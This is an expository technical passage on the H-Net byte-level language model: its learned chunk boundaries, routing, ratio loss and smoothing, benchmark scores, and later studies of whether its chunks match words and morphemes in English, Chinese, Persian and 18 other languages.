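A one-stage H-Net has an encoder that reads every byte, a main network that reads only the chunks, and a decoder that predicts the next byte. The encoder and decoder each have four Mamba-2 layers. These are state-space layers, a kind of recurrent layer that carries a fixed-size state from one byte to the next. The main network is a transformer, so it is not recurrent. It holds roughly nine tenths of the parameters in the 680-million-parameter version.

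The two-stage version replaces the main network with a second, smaller H-Net. Its inner encoder and decoder each combine four Mamba-2 layers with one transformer layer.

Hwang and colleagues found that the network predicted text much less accurately and shortened the sequence less when the encoder and decoder had only transformer layers. Mamba-2 layers helped even when the input was tokens instead of bytes. They attribute the benefit to the fixed-size state, which forces the layers to compress their input. The main network can also be recurrent. On human DNA, a version with Mamba-2 layers throughout the main network did slightly better than one with a transformer there.

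### Choosing the boundaries

Let $\hat{x}_t$ be the encoder's output at byte $t$. The routing module compares it with the output at the previous byte:

$$p_t = \frac{1 - \cos\theta_t}{2}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the angle between the vectors $W_q \hat{x}_t$ and $W_k \hat{x}_{t-1}$, where $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices. The value of $p_t$ rises from 0 when the vectors point the same way to 1 when they point in opposite directions. The boundary indicator $b_t$ is 1 if $p_t$ is at least 0.5, which means that the angle is at least 90°. The first byte always counts as a boundary.

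H-Net passes only the vectors at boundaries to its main network. A second stage can place its boundaries only at these positions, so each of its chunks consists of whole first-stage chunks. The equations of the 2016 network did not quite guarantee this nesting.

Hwang and colleagues chose the cosine because they expected neighbouring vectors to differ most where the context changes, for example between morphemes, words or phrases. Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *SOMBRERO*, suggest a different reason for its success. Random high-dimensional vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so $p_t$ starts near 0.5 everywhere and moves from there only after the encoder has learned useful features. This delay may keep the network from settling on bad boundaries early in training.

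They tested this on artificial sequences with random change points. A simpler detector, which reads one vector at a time, trained badly in H-Net's original design. After they changed the smoothing step described below, the simpler detector did better than the cosine detector. So a model can learn useful boundaries without comparing neighbouring vectors, at least on this artificial task.

### Setting the number of chunks

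Unlike the 2016 network, H-Net has a term in its training objective that controls the number of boundaries, the ratio loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\Big((N-1)FG + (1-F)(1-G)\Big)$$

Here $F$ is the share of positions with a boundary, $G$ is the average of $p_t$, and $N$ is the target number of bytes per chunk. $F$ comes from a threshold and has no useful derivative, so the training signal passes through $G$:

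$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}}}{\partial G} = \frac{N}{N-1}\,(NF - 1)$$

If boundaries are more frequent than one in $N$, the derivative is positive and training lowers the probabilities; if boundaries are rarer, training raises the probabilities. For example, with $N = 6$ and a boundary at every fourth byte, the derivative is $1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$.

The ratio loss has a weight of 0.03 in the total loss, so the target is approximate. With $N = 6$, the smaller one-stage network averaged 4.8 bytes per chunk. The target matters for the linguistic question because cutting this English text at spaces gives an average of 6.0 bytes per chunk. Hwang and colleagues therefore set a target of about as many cuts as there are spaces, though they did not specify that the cuts should fall at spaces.

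### Returning to bytes

The decoder needs a vector for every byte, while the main network produces one output $\hat{z}_j$ per chunk. H-Net first smooths the outputs with a running average:

$$\bar{z}_j = P_j\,\hat{z}_j + (1 - P_j)\,\bar{z}_{j-1}$$

where $P_j$ is the boundary probability at the start of chunk $j$. It then copies $\bar{z}_j$ to every byte up to the next boundary. The following table shows this for *the cat* and a space, with invented probabilities.

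| Bytes | Boundary probability at the first of them | What the decoder receives from the main network |
|---|---|---|
| t, h, e | 1.0 | $\hat{z}_1$ |
| space, c, a, t | 0.9 | $0.9\,\hat{z}_2 + 0.1\,\hat{z}_1$ |
| space | 0.6 | $0.6\,\hat{z}_3 + 0.36\,\hat{z}_2 + 0.04\,\hat{z}_1$ |

At the first space, the main network receives the encoder's summary of *the* and the space. Its output helps the decoder predict *c*, *a*, *t* and the next space. When a boundary has a low probability, the model gives more weight to the output from earlier chunks, which limits the effect of a misplaced boundary.

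The network also multiplies each copied vector by a confidence value $c_t$, which is $p_t$ at a boundary and $1 - p_t$ elsewhere. A straight-through estimator sets this value to 1 in the forward pass but keeps the derivative of $c_t$ in the backward pass. The network then adds a linear projection of the encoder's output at that byte, so spelling details still reach the decoder.

H-Net gives the threshold no derivative, whereas the 2016 network used a substitute derivative for it. Training changes the probabilities through the smoothing weights, the confidence values and the ratio loss, and a boundary appears or disappears when $p_t$ crosses 0.5. Removing the smoothing step made chunk length fluctuate severely during training and made prediction much worse. Removing the straight-through estimator or the cosine did less harm.

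H-Net also has no counterpart to FLUSH, and its encoder carries its state across boundaries. Chung and colleagues thought that losing the state at each boundary kept boundaries sparse in their model, so H-Net needs something else to limit their number. Hwang and colleagues warn that without the ratio loss, the network might keep nearly every vector or discard too many.

### Prediction scores

Hwang and colleagues trained networks of two sizes on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages in English. They matched the networks by computation per byte, so their parameter counts differ. The table gives bits per byte (the byte-level counterpart of bits per character) and mean accuracy in per cent on seven language-understanding tests.

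| Network | Parameters | Bits per byte | Accuracy | Parameters, larger size | Bits per byte | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a tokeniser | 760 million | 0.756 | 53.3 | 1.3 billion | 0.730 | 55.5 |
| Mamba-2 on bytes, no chunks | 190 million | 0.845 | 44.3 | – | – | – |
| H-Net, cut every six bytes | 850 million | 0.780 | 51.6 | – | – | – |
| H-Net, cut at spaces | 850 million | 0.755 | 53.4 | 1.6 billion | 0.726 | 57.1 |
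| H-Net, one learned stage | 680 million | 0.755 | 53.6 | 1.3 billion | 0.728 | 56.2 |
| H-Net, two learned stages | 870 million | 0.743 | 55.5 | 1.6 billion | 0.715 | 58.2 |

The position of the cuts matters, since cutting every six bytes is much worse than cutting at spaces. But with one stage, learning where to cut brings almost no improvement over cutting at spaces. In the final scores, the two versions are level at the smaller size and the one with fixed cuts is slightly ahead at the larger size, although Hwang and colleagues call the learned version stronger. The learned version does use fewer parameters.

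The two-stage network performs best at both sizes and has about as many parameters as the network that cuts at spaces. Its lead could come from good boundaries or simply from having a second stage. A two-stage network with fixed boundaries would have distinguished between these explanations, but Hwang and colleagues did not train one.

The learned cuts helped more in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. The two-stage network scored 0.703 bits per byte, against 0.740 for a transformer with a tokeniser and 0.748 for an H-Net with the space rule. It also did best on a test of pronoun reference, scoring 66.3 per cent against 59.9 for the transformer and 62.9 for the space-rule H-Net. On computer code, which has many spaces and line breaks, the two H-Nets performed almost equally well.

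The Chinese result does not show that H-Net finds Chinese words, since Hwang and colleagues did not compare its chunks with word boundaries. H-Net's chunks averaged 5.8 bytes, or nearly two characters, while the space rule produced chunks of little more than one character. Longer chunks save computation, which Hwang and colleagues spent on a deeper main network, with 30 layers instead of 19. Some of the gain may therefore come from the chunks' length rather than their position.

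### The pictured boundaries

For English, too, the evidence on where H-Net cuts comes from a visualization of a short passage, without a count of correct and incorrect boundaries. The one-stage network cut mostly at spaces and similar characters. In the two-stage network, the first stage cut at spaces and also at the opening characters of words. The second stage joined these pieces into words, the numbering *(ii)*, and word pairs like *the backbone* and *such as*.

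Hwang and colleagues attribute the cuts at the start of a word to predictability, since the rest of the word is easy to guess after the first few characters. Chung and colleagues had given a similar explanation when their detector split *telephone* after *tele*.

The word pairs are weak evidence that H-Net's chunks correspond to phrases. *The backbone* can be a noun phrase, but *such as* needs a noun phrase after it to form a constituent. Both pairs are common, and frequency alone can produce such units. SuperBPE, a tokeniser that builds its vocabulary from frequent sequences, also forms units that cross spaces.

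The chunk lengths allow a rough check on the claim about spaces. The smaller one-stage network placed a boundary every 4.8 bytes on average, while the space rule places one every 6.0. Even if the network found every boundary of the space rule, these would be only $4.8/6.0$, or 80 per cent, of the network's boundaries, so at least a fifth of them were somewhere else.

A second picture shows where the one-stage network cuts the same passage after some of the spaces are deleted. It often still cuts between words, so it does not react only to the space character. This goes further than anything shown for the 2016 network, which failed to find words when Kawakami and colleagues trained it on text without spaces. But H-Net's test was easier, because it had been trained on English text with spaces and only had to recognise familiar words when a few spaces were missing.

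Neitemeier and colleagues also note that the boundary evidence for H-Net was mainly qualitative. Their own measure, boundary enrichment, compares how hard the next byte is to predict at chunk starts and elsewhere:

$$B = \frac{\text{average surprisal of the next byte at chunk starts}}{\text{average surprisal of the next byte at all positions}}$$

If the average surprisal of the next byte is 3 bits at chunk starts and 1 bit overall, $B$ is 3. A cut at a space scores well because the first letter of a new word is usually hard to predict. A cut inside a word can score just as well if the next letter is uncertain, so $B$ does not distinguish linguistic boundaries from other places where the next byte is hard to predict.

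Their network, SOMBRERO, is trained directly to give high boundary probabilities where the next byte is hard to predict. It adds the penalty $(1 - \pi_{t+1} - p_t)^2$, where $p_t$ is the boundary probability and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the probability that the network gave to the byte that actually came next. They report that this gave networks of about a billion parameters a better balance between accuracy and computation. This supports the view that useful cuts come before something hard to predict, whether or not a linguist would cut there.

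### A target that changes during training

In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) kept the target $N$ at 5.0 for the first 60 per cent of training steps and then raised it steadily to 6.5. The target was also supposed to rise by a further 5 per cent whenever the recent loss fell below 0.05. This probably never happened, because their best network's final score of 0.760 bits per byte equals a loss of about 0.53 nats per byte, and training programs normally measure loss in nats.

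The method is compared with a "fixed-rate" baseline, an ordinary one-stage H-Net with a constant target of 6. The name is a little misleading because the baseline learns where to place its chunks, which vary in length.

In the passage Dang and colleagues show in a figure, the baseline split *checking* into *ch* and *ecking*, attached *the* to the second piece, and cut *model* into three. The network with the changing target kept both words whole. Dang and colleagues take this as a sign that their method captures linguistic structure better. It did better on these two words, but they did not count boundaries over a larger text. Neither network split *checking* into its morphemes, *check* and *-ing*.

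The two 1.3-billion-parameter networks in this comparison had almost the same average chunk length, 4.35 and 4.37 bytes, and close prediction scores, 0.766 and 0.760. If the picture is typical, segmentation changed a good deal while prediction hardly changed, as in the 2018 replication of the multiscale LSTM.

### Scores against Persian morphemes

Languages with long inflected words are a better test than English, because a network cannot find their morphemes by cutting at spaces. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025), in *H-NET++*, annotated the morpheme boundaries in 2,000 Persian sentences. Their modified H-Net had 76.3 per cent precision and 71.5 per cent recall, for an F1 of 73.8. Their version of the original H-Net had an F1 of 68.4.

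They state that the network learned this without explicit morphological supervision, but their training loss contains a term that rewards cuts at morpheme boundaries, which they took from a rule-based analyser. The score of 73.8 therefore partly measures agreement with labels they supplied. They also trained a network without this term, but reported only its prediction and task scores, not its F1. The router also has the advantage that, unlike the original, it reads the text in both directions and can use later letters to place a boundary.

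The 68.4 figure would be more interesting if it came from the H-Net of Hwang and colleagues, but that is doubtful. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama write that chunks in the original model cannot attend to each other, but its transformer lets them do so.

The scoring is also hard to follow. One baseline cuts the text every 256 bytes, so it should hit about one in 256 morpheme boundaries, but its published recall is 27.8 per cent. Another baseline, ByT5, has an F1 of 52.3 even though it does not divide the text into chunks.

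Written Persian also contains a cue, the zero-width non-joiner. This invisible character separates the parts of many compounds, and often separates a prefix or plural ending from its stem. The modified network has a special input for it. In the published examples, *daneshgah* ("university") stays whole, while *dānesh-gāh* becomes two chunks and *mi-nevis-am* ("I write") becomes three. If the hyphens stand for the invisible character, as they do in the paper's list of its uses, most of these cuts simply follow a marker in the input.

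### Scores in 18 languages

By contrast, the broadest measurement found very little agreement between H-Net's chunks and morphology. In *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained H-Nets on 18 languages, including Persian, Turkish, Finnish, Tamil and Telugu, and compared the chunk boundaries with morphologically annotated words. The F1 was below 0.1 in every language.

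Their score counts only boundaries inside words. For *reaping*, the cut *reap-ing* scores 1, *re-ap-ing* scores 0.67 and *rea-ping* scores 0. A network that cut only at spaces would also score 0, even if it separated every word correctly. A low score in English is therefore compatible with the pictures Hwang and colleagues published.

This defence does not work for Malayalam, Tamil or Telugu, where H-Net cut each word into about five pieces and still missed the morphemes. Its scores in these languages look no better than chance. In a word of eight three-byte characters with one morpheme boundary, four cuts at random bytes would give an average F1 of 0.07, and four random cuts between characters would give 0.23.

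However, the networks had only about 3 million parameters each, and the training text for each language was equivalent to only 250,000 English sentences. The smaller one-stage H-Net of Hwang and colleagues had more than 200 times as many parameters. Larger networks might find more morphemes, so the result is better evidence about the objective at a small scale than about H-Net in general.

Persian has an F1 of 68.4 per cent in one study and less than 10 per cent in the other. The size of the network, the invisible character and the different scoring may all contribute to this gap. Neither study included Chinese, and neither compared the chunks with phrases.

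Vemula and Krishnamurthy also trained a subword segmental language model, which considers every way of cutting a word and adds up their probabilities. It had even fewer parameters, about 2 million, but its F1 ranged from about 0.26 in Telugu to 0.65 in Hindi. Small size alone therefore does not prevent a network from finding morphemes. However, this model had more help, because its chunks could not cross word boundaries or exceed five characters, and it started with a list of the 10,000 most frequent words. Learning the cuts together with the language model was not always an advantage. In Hebrew, some tokenisers fixed in advance matched the morphemes almost perfectly, while the segmental model had an F1 of about 0.63.

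In English, the segmental model changed its division of *reaping* from *rea-ping* to the correct *reap-ing* within a few hundred training steps and kept it. In Tamil, it divided one example word correctly at step 450 but incorrectly by step 7,150. Its average score for Tamil also rose early in training, then fell back to about 0.3. Vemula and Krishnamurthy infer that in such languages the model's divisions come to match morphemes less closely because other divisions are better for prediction.
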